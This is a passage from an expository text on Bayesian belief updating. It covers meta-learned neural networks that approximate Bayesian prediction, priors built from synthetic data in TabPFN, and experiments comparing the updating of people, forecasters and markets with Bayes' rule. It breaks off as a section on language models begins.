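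Researchers can also look for errors that no limit on computation would explain. Because λ can't be negative, computation-limited updating can weaken the effect of evidence but never reverse it. In a 1975 study by the psychologist Daniel Batson, Christians read a fabricated news report saying that the New Testament's writers had known that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who believed the report became more convinced that he was.

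## Learning the update instead of computing it

The methods in the last section start afresh with each question. The doctor who has seen a thousand positive tests and says "about one in ten" did the work over years of experience, so each new answer takes almost no effort.

Computer scientists call this amortised inference, because it spreads the work of learning over all the later answers. They usually do it with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights to improve the network's answers. If the training rewards good predictions in the right way, the best answers a network can learn to give are the Bayesian ones, even though nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it.

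### Why the best predictor is Bayesian

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why this happens. Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. In the paper's set-up, a computer picks a task θ, such as a coin with a particular bias, with probability P(θ). It then generates a sequence x from that task, such as ten tosses of the coin, with probability P(x | θ). The network never sees θ and predicts each item from the items before it. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the items that actually occurred gives q(x), its probability for the whole sequence, and its log score is −log q(x).

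The network's expected log score over all tasks and sequences is

Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) [−log q(x)].

The penalty depends on the sequence but not on the task it came from, so one can add up the tasks first. Let P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ), the overall probability of the sequence in training. The expected score is then −Σ_x P(x) log q(x). Subtracting and adding Σ_x P(x) log P(x) splits this into two parts:

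expected log score of q = −Σ_x P(x) log P(x) + D(P‖q).

The first part is the score of a predictor that uses P itself, so it doesn't depend on the network. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if q equals P and positive otherwise, so the best possible predictor is P.

Predicting with P means conditioning on the sequence so far, because

P(next | past) = Σ_θ P(θ | past) P(next | θ, past).

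The posterior predictive distribution averages the predictions that each task would make, weighted by the posterior probability of that task. The prior is P(θ), the frequency of each task θ in training, so whoever chooses the training tasks also chooses the prior. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) traces the theorem behind this to Aitchison, who proved in 1975 that no other prediction has a better expected log score.

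### Coins with unknown biases

Suppose each training task is a coin whose probability of heads, p, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a million training sequences, about 250,000 begin with three heads, because the average of p³ is 1/4. About 200,000 begin with four heads, because the average of p⁴ is 1/5. Three heads are therefore followed by a fourth 80% of the time, and a network that learns this frequency will predict heads with probability 0.8. This matches the Bayesian answer, which after h heads in n tosses is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

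After three heads, a network that always predicted 0.5 would incur an expected extra penalty of 0.28 bits on the fourth toss. A network that predicted the proportion of heads so far would predict 1, and would incur an infinite penalty a fifth of the time.

If nine in ten training coins were fair and the tenth had two heads, the best answer after the same three heads would be about 0.74 instead of 0.8. Which answer is correct depends on the training coins, just as Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal machine, and no choice of machine is the correct one. Ortega and colleagues mention that one could even generate the training sequences with randomly chosen computer programs, which would make Solomonoff's prior the target, though a network could only approximate it because it is incomputable.

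Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. Its weights stayed fixed after training, but it had a memory, a set of numbers that changed with every toss. An ideal predictor only has to store the number of heads and tails so far, so it should be in the same state after heads-tails as after tails-heads. Its possible states therefore form a grid, with one state for each pair of counts. When the researchers plotted the trained network's memory in two dimensions, it closely resembled this grid.

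### Learning to act

Ortega and colleagues also describe how to train systems that choose actions. Suppose a player has two slot machines and one of them pays out more often. During training, an expert knows which machine is better and would always play it. The network learns to predict the expert's choice from the results of its own plays, and then acts on its prediction. If the results so far make it 70% likely that the left machine is better, the network should play the left machine 70% of the time. Statisticians call this Thompson sampling. The driver who imagined the traffic once and took whichever route was faster was doing the same thing.

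The training sequences must contain the network's own plays, not the expert's. Otherwise the network could learn to copy the expert's earlier choices, because these reveal which machine is better. When it later played alone, it would treat its own first guess as good evidence about which machine was better.

A different kind of training uses only the payouts, without an expert. For each action, the network estimates the total reward it can expect from then on. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the sum of the next reward and the estimate at the next step. The network acts at random at first and relies more on its estimates as they improve. If the training succeeds, the network will sometimes play the machine that currently looks worse, because the result could improve its later choices. Good gives the same reason for seeking evidence, but here the network also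 takes into account the reward it gives up to get that evidence. Ortega and colleagues say that such a policy is far harder to learn than Thompson sampling.

Ortega and colleagues show that meta-learning can also arise from a single endless stream of observations that nobody has divided into tasks. A system with finite memory must return to some memory state again and again. The stretches between these returns work like separate training sequences, each with its own hidden starting conditions. What the system learns from them is hard to control. Language models also learn by predicting the next item under a log score, and a later section covers how closely their updating matches Bayes' rule.

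### Comparing networks with the ideal

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks with known ideal solutions. In ten of them, the network predicted coin tosses, rolls of a three-sided die, or numbers drawn from a bell curve or an exponential distribution. In the other four, it played two slot machines. Each episode lasted 20 steps and began with a new, randomly chosen coin, die, distribution or pair of machines. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks for each task and compared them with the ideal solution over 500 episodes.

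For the prediction tasks, Mikulik and colleagues calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal prediction and the network's at every step and summed it over each episode. The average total is D(P‖q), the extra penalty in the result above. For the slot machines, they compared total rewards, because several ways of playing can be equally good. The trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the ideal on both measures. Networks that started with different random weights behaved differently early in training but behaved the same by the end. In the plotted episodes, the networks still did well at 30 steps, ten more than in training.

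Two systems can give the same answers but work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memories with those of the ideal solutions. The ideal solutions need to track only two to four numbers, depending on the task. A network's memory had 64 numbers for the prediction tasks and 512 for the slot machines. After training, between 88% and 97% of the variation in a network's memory lay along as few dimensions as the ideal solution uses. This isn't evidence that the networks had learned anything, because the figures for untrained networks were 93% to 98%.

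A better test was to translate a state of the network into a state of the ideal predictor, or the reverse, and see whether the output stayed the same. Translating from the network to the ideal predictor worked well, but translating the other way sometimes gave quite different outputs. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the networks retain more information than the task requires. A network may be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while the ideal predictor is in the same state after both, so the ideal predictor's state doesn't determine which network state it should translate into.

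The networks therefore seem to track what the ideal predictor tracks, along with some irrelevant detail. However, the tasks had to be easy enough for someone to work out the ideal solution, so they could be solved without a network. Mikulik and colleagues point out that on harder tasks the network may be unable to represent the ideal solution, or training may not find it.

### Trained networks as models of people

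Binz and colleagues propose using such networks in psychology, in place of Bayesian models that researchers write by hand. In their example, a biologist has found three insects of a new species, with lengths of 16, 12 and 15 cm. Species' average lengths have a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, and lengths within a species have a standard deviation of 2 cm. The Bayesian prediction for the next insect is 13.8 cm, with a standard deviation of 2.3 cm. This is slightly below the three insects' average of 14.3 cm because most species are smaller. Binz and colleagues trained a network on imaginary species of this kind, and its predictions closely resembled the Bayesian ones.

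The network has an advantage when the prior or the likelihood is unknown. An insect's length also depends on its age, its genes and the climate, and nobody could write down a likelihood that accounts for all of these. But one could train a network directly on a large database of measurements from many species. By contrast, a hand-written model of how people learn the relation between two quantities needed an explicit prior, and its designers assumed that 98.8% of relations are linear, 1.1% are quadratic and 0.1% have some other shape. The model fitted people's behaviour well, but Binz and colleagues note that nobody knows how often these shapes occur in the world.

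Training on real data doesn't remove the need for a prior, because the database acts as the prior. If collectors mostly pick up large insects, the network will predict lengths that are too large for the species as a whole, even if it does Bayesian inference correctly from that prior. This may even be useful in psychology, since people's experience is also a biased sample.

Binz and colleagues also like that researchers can limit a network's size and see which errors appear. In a 2022 study, Binz and others limited the number of bits needed to describe a network that learned to choose between two options. When the network was given information about which feature mattered most, it learned to decide by a single feature. When it was given only whether each feature counted for or against an option, it learned to weight all the features equally. Psychologists had already proposed both shortcuts,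 and in follow-up experiments people used each one under the same conditions as the network.

### Choosing a prior by making up data

If the training tasks act as the prior, one can give a network a chosen prior by generating suitable data. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes how this is done for TabPFN, a prior-fitted network for tables of data. The network trains on many artificial data sets drawn from the prior, learning to predict values it hasn't been shown. The original TabPFN used a mixture of artificial processes, including some in which variables cause one another. After training, a hospital, for example, can give the network records of patients with known outcomes along with those of new patients. The network then predicts the new patients' outcomes without changing its weights.

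The networks and the tables they can handle have grown much larger, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on the version it released that September.

| Version | Rows | Columns | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN-v2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7–11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53–58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

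TabPFN-3.5 came first on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real data sets. It took a fifth of the time of AutoGluon, a system that automatically tunes and combines many models, and beat it by 130 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 68% of comparisons. It also came first on a benchmark that uses proper scoring rules to judge whole predicted distributions. These results are strong evidence that a network can learn useful updating from invented data alone.

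These benchmarks measure success on real data, not closeness to the exact posterior under the artificial prior. One sign that the network's updating isn't exact is that TabPFN-3.5, by default, combines eight predictions, each from a rearranged copy of the same table. An exact Bayesian calculation that treats rows and columns as interchangeable would give the same answer for every arrangement, so combining them would add nothing.

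The choice of prior matters most when the new cases differ from the known ones. Earlier versions of TabPFN fell behind well-tuned conventional models when predicting for a hospital or country missing from the known rows, or for a later period. Prior Labs responded by adding artificial data sets in which the cases to predict come from a different group. TabPFN-3.5 did better than its predecessor on such problems, and matched the best conventional models on tables with up to 100,000 rows. On the full benchmark, tuned conventional networks still did best on grouped, time-ordered and large data sets. The new version also had a wider network and a new way of encoding values, so the better prior may explain only part of the improvement.

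A network can also carry a prior in its initial weights. Binz and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which McCoy and others trained a network on many artificial languages to find initial weights from which it could learn a new one quickly. The resulting weights included, for example, a tendency to treat certain sounds as vowels. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), McCoy and Griffiths used a similar method to train the prior of a Bayesian model of language learning into a network. The network could then learn formal patterns from a few examples, as the Bayesian model could. It could also learn some English grammar from ordinary sentences, which hand-written Bayesian models usually can't handle.

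### What a small network learns to ignore

People make two opposite mistakes when they combine a prior with evidence. In some experiments they pay too little attention to the evidence, and in others they neglect the base rate. The computation-limited rule in the last section can explain only the first mistake, because it leaves the prior at full weight. Dasgupta (2019), in *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*, describes both with a weighted form of Bayes' rule:

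credence in h ∝ (likelihood of h)^a × (prior of h)^b.

Bayes' rule has a = b = 1. Someone who underreacts to the evidence has an a below 1, and someone who neglects the base rate has a b below 1. The formula doesn't explain why the weights change from one situation to another.

*A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) argues that people learn these weights. In this theory, the brain contains a recognition model, which takes in a question and returns credences. Learning adjusts the model so that its credences are, on average, as close as possible to the true posterior. Because the model's capacity is limited, it becomes more accurate on common questions than on rare ones, and it learns to neglect whichever source of information has been less informative in the past.

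A learner much simpler than theirs shows how this can happen. Let x be the logarithm of the prior odds and y the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that the right answer is x + y. The learner answers bx + ay, and training reduces its average squared error. Without any limit on capacity, it would learn a = b = 1 whatever problems it met. Now suppose that large weights are costly, and add a penalty of c(a² + b²) to the error. If x and y vary independently around zero, the best weights are

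b = V(x) / (V(x) + c) and a = V(y) / (V(y) + c),

where V stands for the variance over past problems. A source that has varied a lot gets a weight close to 1, because ignoring it would have caused large errors. A source that has hardly varied gets a weight close to zero.

The table shows what two such learners would conclude from one positive result in the medical example, with c = 1 and variances of 4 and 0.25.

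| Past problems | Weight of prior | Weight of evidence | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates varied more | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| Evidence varied more | 0.2 | 0.8 | 72% |
| Exact Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 9% |

The second learner commits the base-rate fallacy. In the problems it learned from, nearly all base rates were between 27% and 73%, so giving them little weight did little harm. A base rate of 1% is far outside that range.

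The theory has to explain how people could learn this without ever finding out the true posterior. In the medical example, nobody tells the doctor that the right credence was 9%. But the divergence of a credence q from the posterior can be written as

D(q‖posterior) = Σ_h q(h) log [q(h) / (P(h) P(e | h))] + log P(e).

The last term does not depend on q, so a learner can reduce the divergence by reducing the first term, which contains only the prior and the likelihoods. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in the log-score result, but its minimum is still at the exact posterior if the learner can represent it.

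Dasgupta and colleagues tested the theory by changing the mix of questions that people faced in an experiment, and they report that this systematically controlled both kinds of underreaction. When the experimenter chooses the questions, the theory predicts the direction of the error in advance. Otherwise the theory would be too flexible. A researcher could explain almost any error afterwards by assuming that the person had previously seen a suitable mix of questions, much as one can by choosing λ in the computation-limited rule.

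Binz and colleagues add that a network with only one hidden unit, the smallest possible middle layer, reproduced both base-rate neglect and underreaction to evidence in the same study. They know of no hand-written Bayesian model that captures all of that study's findings. The theory also fits an earlier result in Dasgupta's thesis, that people reuse parts of one inference in the next, which a method that started afresh with each question would not do.

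### When training falls short

The log-score result describes the best possible predictor, and a real network may be too small to match it. Twenty coin tosses have about a million possible sequences, but the ideal predictor needs only the number of heads, which has 21 possible values. Many tasks can't be simplified this way, and Ortega and colleagues point out that the number of histories a network must distinguish can then grow exponentially with their length. When Mikulik and colleagues gave some networks only the last few observations instead of a memory, the networks performed dramatically worse. Letting them see more past observations nearly restored their performance on some tasks, but on others the improvement levelled off.

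A large enough network may still not learn the ideal solution. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees training will find it, and they cite a 2021 study in which it didn't. They also describe a result by Kumar and others, who trained networks only on tasks that followed simple abstract rules. People found these tasks easier than similar tasks without such rules, but the networks did better on the tasks without them. A network that had learned the ideal solution for its training tasks should have been able to exploit the rules.

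Training can also leave a network badly wrong about rare evidence, because the expected score weights each situation by how often it occurs. In the medical example, the base-rate fallacy added a penalty of about 2.6 bits. A network could make an error that large on one question in every 260, answer the rest exactly, and have an average extra penalty of only 0.01 bits. The hardness results still apply to a trained network, because it answers quickly.

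Suppose a network learns from coins whose biases all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and then sees 20 heads in a row. The exact Bayesian probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.57, because the prior rules out any bias above 0.6. But only about five training sequences in a million would begin with 20 heads. A network trained on 100,000 sequences would probably never see one, so its answer could be 0.57, 0.9 or anything else without affecting its training score.

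If the coin has two heads, 0.57 is a poor prediction, and a network that guessed 0.9 would do better than one that had learned the update perfectly. The model is misspecified in this case, meaning that its set of hypotheses doesn't contain the truth, a problem discussed in a later section. The log-score result assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Mikulik and colleagues' networks still performed well with ten extra steps, but the tosses came from the same kinds of coin. A doctor who learned the update well from one hospital's cases has no guarantee that it will work at another hospital with different patients.

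## How closely people's updating matches Bayes' rule

To measure how well people update, researchers need problems whose right answers they can calculate. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards and his student Larry Phillips used bags of poker chips. One bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is 70% blue and 30% red. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Participants see, for example, eight red chips and four blue ones, and estimate the probability that they came from the mostly red bag.

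Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves odds of (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, and a credence of 97%. Benjamin's 2019 review of such experiments, *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, cites Edwards's report that most people say 70% or 80%. In the studies Phillips and Edwards published in 1966, people's final credences were also less extreme than Bayes' rule implies.

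Edwards invented the twelve-chip example as an illustration, but Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put almost the same question to people in 1972. In their version, two thirds of the cards in one deck carried one letter and the rest carried another, and the second deck had the opposite mix. Different groups saw samples of different sizes.

| Cards for and against the first deck | Median answer | Correct answer |
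|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 68% | 80% |
| 8 and 4 | 70% | 94% |
| 40 and 20 | 70% | 99.9999% |

The proportion of favourable cards is two thirds in every row, and people's answers hardly changed. But the strength of the evidence depends on how many more favourable cards there are than unfavourable ones, and that difference rises from 2 to 20. Few people would guess that, by the same rule, 51 favourable cards out of 100 are exactly as strong evidence as two out of two. Benjamin considers this experiment's result extreme, because in most others people gave some weight to sample size, though too little.

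### Separate weights for evidence and priors

Psychologists called this underreaction to evidence *conservatism*. In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced a way to measure it and base-rate neglect at once. It uses the weighted form of Bayes' rule from the last section, with logarithms taken on both sides:

log (reported odds) = a × log (likelihood ratio) + b × log (prior odds)

Researchers give people many problems, calculate the likelihood ratio and prior odds for each, and find the values of a and b that best predict the answers. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule has a = b = 1. If both bags are equally likely beforehand, the logarithm of the prior odds is 0, so any error must come from how people weigh the evidence.

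Benjamin pooled the results of many such experiments. In some, people saw the whole sample at once, while in others they saw it in stages and gave a new credence after each.

| Experiments | Weight of evidence (a) | Weight of prior (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Whole sample at once, paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Sample in stages | 0.53 | 0.88 |

A weight of 0.20 would give an answer of 66% to Edwards's question, and a weight of 0.38 would give 79%, close to what he reported. The textbook chapter *The Bayesian brain* treats the weight of the prior as close enough to 1 to ignore the difference. That is reasonable for samples seen in stages but not for samples seen all at once.

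The same person can show both conservatism and base-rate neglect, and the two errors can cancel. In the medical example, the prior odds were 1 to 99 and each positive result had a likelihood ratio of 10. A doctor who gave the evidence a weight of 0.20 and the prior odds a weight of 0.60 would have a credence of 9% after one positive result, which is correct. If the doctor saw two positive results together, the credence would be 14% instead of the correct 50%. So a single accurate answer is weak evidence that someone is updating correctly.

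These calculations are only illustrations, because Benjamin stresses that the weights change from problem to problem. For a single draw, the weight people gave the evidence averaged 0.70, or 0.86 in paid experiments. It was lower for larger samples and for bags whose contents differed more. People therefore came closest to Bayes' rule when they had little evidence to combine.

When evidence arrives in stages, neglecting the prior has a further effect. Yesterday's posterior is today's prior, so someone who gives priors a weight of 0.88 discounts all the earlier evidence again at every step. After ten more steps, an old observation has only 28% of its original influence. If L is the logarithm of each new likelihood ratio, and every new observation points the same way, the logarithm of the person's odds can never go beyond the value x at which

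x = 0.88x + 0.53L,

which is about 4.4L. Suppose the bags are 60% and 40% red and every chip drawn is red. A person with these weights would never be more than 86% sure of the mostly red bag, although after 20 red chips the right credence is 99.97%.

An average weight can also hide large differences between people. In several studies, a third to a half of participants didn't change their credence at all after a new signal. One researcher concluded that these people accounted for all of the average underreaction, but others found that even the people who updated did so too little.

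Few experiments have tested whether people can learn to update more accurately. In a 1975 study, Donnell and DuCharme told participants the correct answer after each of 60 problems. The underreaction disappeared, mostly within the first ten problems. But when participants then got a new kind of problem that untrained people usually answer correctly, they overreacted. They seem to have learned to give more extreme answers rather than to weigh evidence. In a 1969 study, however, participants with extensive training did update as Bayes' rule requires.

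### Weak and strong evidence

Underreaction was so common in these experiments that Benjamin called it "by far the dominant direction of bias". However, the researchers had mostly used fairly strong evidence. In every experiment with a single draw and symmetrical bags, the draw pointed to the right bag at least 60% of the time. Much of the evidence people get in daily life is weaker, such as one more opinion poll or a friendly remark from the boss.

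Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested a much wider range. They showed 500 people a single card from one of two equally likely decks. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds, by an amount that varied from question to question. If S is the true strength of the evidence, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people on average responded as though it were

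0.88 × S^0.76.

The table converts this curve into credences.

| Correct credence | Credence on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 51% | 51.9% |
| 55% | 56.5% |
| 64% | 64.1% |
| 80% | 75.5% |
| 95% | 88.1% |

People overreacted to cards that pointed to the right deck less than 64% of the time and underreacted to cards that did so more often. They treated the weakest cards as about twice as strong as they were, but this put their credences off by only about one percentage point and added very little to their expected Brier score. Underreacting to cards that pointed to the right deck 95% of the time added about 60 times as much.

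Augenblick and colleagues think that people usually know which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Someone with no idea of its strength would treat every signal as moderately strong, and so overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. Someone with a rough idea would do the same to a lesser degree. This behaviour is sensible for a person who can't judge strength precisely. The explanation differs from those based on small samples or learned weights. If it is right, the effect should be smaller in people who can judge strength better, and it was smaller after more practice and in people who did well on a test of careful reasoning.

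In a second experiment, the prior was a quarter, a third or a half. The same pattern appeared, but the weight of the prior was 0.98, so there was almost no base-rate neglect. Benjamin's pooled estimate of 0.60 for samples shown at once therefore does not hold in every experiment.

In a third experiment, on a subject the participants knew well, Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win, described the next event in the game, and asked again. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence of who will win, while one late in a close game may decide the result. Judged against an outside statistical estimate, the fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to those in the fourth.

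Misjudging the strength of evidence also affects which evidence people look for. In an experiment reported in an earlier draft by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), participants could buy up to three signals before answering. They bought too many weak signals and too few strong ones. I. J. Good's theorem covers only free evidence. When evidence has a price, someone who misjudges its strength can pay more for it than it is worth.

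The pattern has exceptions. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) argues that a signal's strength usually depends on several features, and that people adjust only partly for each. Neglecting one feature produces the usual pattern, but neglecting several can make people overreact to both weak and strong signals. People's reactions also depend on the task. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2021) compared two tasks that used the same information and found that people underreacted when they inferred what lay behind the signals. Augenblick and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people can overreact in other tasks.

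### Everyday predictions

People in these experiments have to combine probabilities they have just been given, which they may find hard for reasons that have little to do with how they normally learn. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) instead tested knowledge people had picked up from life. They asked 350 undergraduates questions such as how much a film would earn in total if it had earned $10 million so far, or how long a poem was if a friend's favourite line was the fifth. Each student answered one question on each of five topics.

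The Bayesian answer needs a prior for the total, T. For most topics, Griffiths and Tenenbaum took this from public records, such as the earnings of 5,302 films and the terms of 2,150 members of the US House of Representatives. They assumed that a person is equally likely to come across the film, poem or person at any point up to T, so the likelihood of the current value t is 1/T if T is at least t, and zero otherwise. They used the median of the posterior as the Bayesian prediction, and the rule for finding it depends on the shape of the prior.

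- Life spans roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 75 years. The prediction is about 75 for a man of 18, 39 or 51, and slightly above his present age if he is already old.
- Film earnings follow a power law, in which most films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts. If the prior is proportional to T^(−γ), multiplying by 1/T gives a posterior whose median is 2^(1/γ) times t. For real films this is about 1.5, so a film that has earned $40 million should end up with about $60 million.
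- Terms in the House roughly follow an Erlang distribution, in which the prior is proportional to T × e^(−T/β). Multiplying by 1/T leaves e^(−T/β), and the median is t plus 0.69β. The prediction adds the same number of years however long the member has served.

The students' median answers followed all three rules. Griffiths and Tenenbaum found them indistinguishable from the Bayesian predictions for life spans, film earnings, film lengths, poems and terms in the House. The answers were also close to the Bayesian predictions for cake baking times, whose distribution has no simple shape. People who always multiplied the current value by one and a half would have done well on film earnings but would have predicted that a man of 75 will live to 112.

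This is good evidence that people's predictions reflect the priors for different topics, contrary to the idea that they generally ignore base rates. *The Bayesian brain* mentions the argument that people struggle with probabilities presented as numbers, which may explain why they do better with priors they have learned from experience.

But the study compared the Bayesian predictions with medians, each based on roughly 25 to 40 students. In a reply also called *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) reproduced these medians with a model that gives each person a small sample. In the model, a person predicts the length of a poem in three steps.

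1. Remember two poems at random.
2. Discard any that are too short to contain the line in question.
3. Give the length of the shorter poem that is left. If none is left, add 30% to the line number.

Mozer and colleagues simulated as many people as had taken part in the original study and calculated the medians. The model fitted the students' medians better than the Bayesian model did on six of the eight topics. For cakes, its error was less than half the Bayesian model's. It failed badly at predicting the lifespan of a man of 96, because hardly anyone remembers a person who lived longer, and adding 30% to his age gives a lifespan of about 125. Adding 3% instead solved the problem, but Mozer and colleagues chose that figure because they knew that very old people rarely live much longer, which is knowledge the model wasn't supposed to use.

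The comparison also shows that an "indistinguishable" result can be weak evidence when the answers hardly vary. For film lengths, both models had slightly larger errors than a flat line at the average of the students' answers. The success with film earnings is much more informative because the right answers range from about $1.5 million to $150 million.

To find out what individuals know, researchers have to question the same person repeatedly. In a 2009 study, Stephan Lewandowsky, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish used each person's answers to generate that person's later questions. The answers did not drift as they should have if people could remember only a few examples. The results suggest that individuals know more than that, so the two-example model is better as a warning about averages than as an account of how people make these predictions.

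### Forecasters and markets

Forecasters of real events usually get their evidence in small pieces over weeks or months. In a 2020 paper, Pavel Atanasov and others studied forecasters in a four-year tournament with almost 500 questions about world politics. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts. Less skilled ones tended to repeat their first judgement or make rare, large changes.

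One would expect this if most news is weak evidence and good forecasters notice a lot of it. It doesn't show that their updates were the right size, since a forecaster who always moves half as far as the evidence warrants also makes small updates. It also doesn't show that updating in smaller steps would make anyone more accurate, because skilled forecasters may start closer to the truth and have less to correct.

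Nobody can calculate the ideal credence for most political questions, so Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin proposed a test in 2021 that doesn't require it. It compares how far a person's credences move with how much uncertainty they remove. For a single update from p to q, movement is (q − p)². The uncertainty in a credence p is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0 and 1. For a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the average of q is p, so

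expected movement = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p².

A Bayesian's expected movement always equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives. In the medical example, the doctor's uncertainty is 0.083 before the second test, and the test will reduce it to 0.050 on average, so the expected movement is 0.033. The same equality holds for the total movement over a series of updates. Someone who swings repeatedly between 30% and 70% and is no more certain at the end has moved too much, and someone who becomes nearly certain with very little movement has moved too little.

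Augenblick and colleagues applied this test to more than 5 million transactions in a sports betting market and to about 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Such prices imply a probability for each outcome. They couldn't observe how strong each piece of news was, so they used the time left until the outcome as a guide, because today's news is more informative about tomorrow's share prices than about prices in three months. The implied probabilities moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified when the outcome was far off, and too little when it was close. For options, the switch from too much movement to too little came about two weeks before they expired.

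The same errors thus appear where people have a lot of money at stake and plenty of practice. But option prices also reflect how much traders dislike risk, so they are an imperfect measure of anyone's credences.

The test can detect when someone reacts too much or too little to evidence, but not when they never looked at it. Suppose a forecaster says 50% for every question and changes that only when the outcome is known. If half the events happen, the movement and the fall in uncertainty are both 0.25 per question, so the forecaster passes, as would an ideal reasoner who had used all the available evidence.

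### Priors chosen afterwards

Any answer a person gives is correct under some prior. Dividing the odds they report by the likelihood ratio gives the prior odds that would make it correct. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that researchers have too much freedom to adjust their models, because they can change the priors, the likelihoods or the goals a model attributes to people until it fits.

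In the card experiment, a suitable prior can easily justify one answer, but not a series of answers that differ only in the evidence. An answer of 70% after eight favourable cards and four unfavourable ones is correct if the prior for the first deck was 13%. To justify the answer after four favourable cards and two unfavourable ones, the prior would have to be 35%, and to justify the answer after 40 and 20, it would have to be about two in a million. People had no reason to start from such different priors, particularly as they knew that the deck had been picked at random.

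Outside the laboratory, nobody tells people the prior, so researchers have to find it some other way. In Griffiths and Tenenbaum's study, students overestimated how long pharaohs would reign. Historical records give a prior with a β of about 9.3, which means one should add 6.5 years to the time a pharaoh has already ruled. The researchers asked 35 other students how long a typical pharaoh reigned, and the median answer was 30 years. This implies a β of 17.9, which means adding about 12 years, and predictions based on it were close to the first group's answers. The first group had apparently reasoned well from a mistaken prior. Measuring that prior explains their error but doesn't bring their predictions any closer to the ideal ones.

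Griffiths and Tenenbaum had no reliable records of how long callers spend on hold, so they chose the prior that best fitted the students' answers. Under that prior, a caller who has waited three minutes should expect to wait about four in all. The close fit on this question is no evidence that people update correctly, because the answers determined the prior.

Sean Tauber and others proposed in 2017 that researchers distinguish two uses of Bayesian models. A model can set a standard for what people ought to conclude, or it can describe how they think without implying that they are right. Researchers can legitimately estimate a prior from people's answers when they are describing how people think. Calling those answers optimal is a different claim, which needs separate evidence about the world.

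Modellers can adjust likelihoods as freely as priors to fit people's judgements. When people lift two objects of equal weight but different size, they judge the smaller one to be heavier. Since larger things tend to weigh more, a prior based on experience should make the larger one seem heavier. *The Bayesian brain* explains that such errors look "anti-Bayesian" but can be consistent with Bayesian inference under certain assumptions about how the brain represents size and weight. These assumptions are less arbitrary than a prior chosen to fit the errors, because recordings of brain activity can test them separately.

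A similar dispute concerns people who seem to become more convinced of a view after seeing evidence against it. In a 1979 experiment, people with strong views on the death penalty read mixed evidence about it and reported stronger views afterwards. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum takes such cases as evidence that belief updating mainly protects people's image of themselves as good and competent. Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, replies that bounded reasoners must select which evidence to use and tend to select what served them well before. Familiar arguments then come to mind more often than new ones, so someone could update correctly on this biased selection and still become more extreme.

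Haydar also points to studies in which people gave more moderate answers to political questions when researchers paid them small amounts for being right. Some of the extreme answers may therefore have been shows of loyalty. But Haydar admits that nobody understands well how people select the evidence they use. Until someone can measure this selection before seeing the answers, researchers can use it to explain almost any result, just as they can use a prior. Even a person who conditions perfectly on a one-sided selection falls short of an ideal that requires all the available evidence.

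## How closely language models' updating matches Bayes' rule

Researchers now give language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, problems much like Ward Edwards's bags of poker chips. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. If the text is a list of coin tosses, researchers can compare the model's probability for "heads" with the Bayesian answer.

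Someone who calls a language model Bayesian may be making any of three claims:

- Prediction: the model's probabilities for the next words are close to those of an ideal reasoner who has read the same text.
- Representation: something inside the model works as a posterior over the possible sources of the text.
- Stated credences: when someone asks the model how likely a thing is, its answers are coherent and change correctly with the evidence.

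A model can predict text well and still give the wrong probability for what the text describes. Suppose people who see eight red chips and four blue ones usually write that the mostly red bag is 75% likely, when the right answer is 97%. A model that predicts their writing perfectly will give "75%" a high probability, even though 75% is the wrong credence about the bag.

### Why predicting text involves inference

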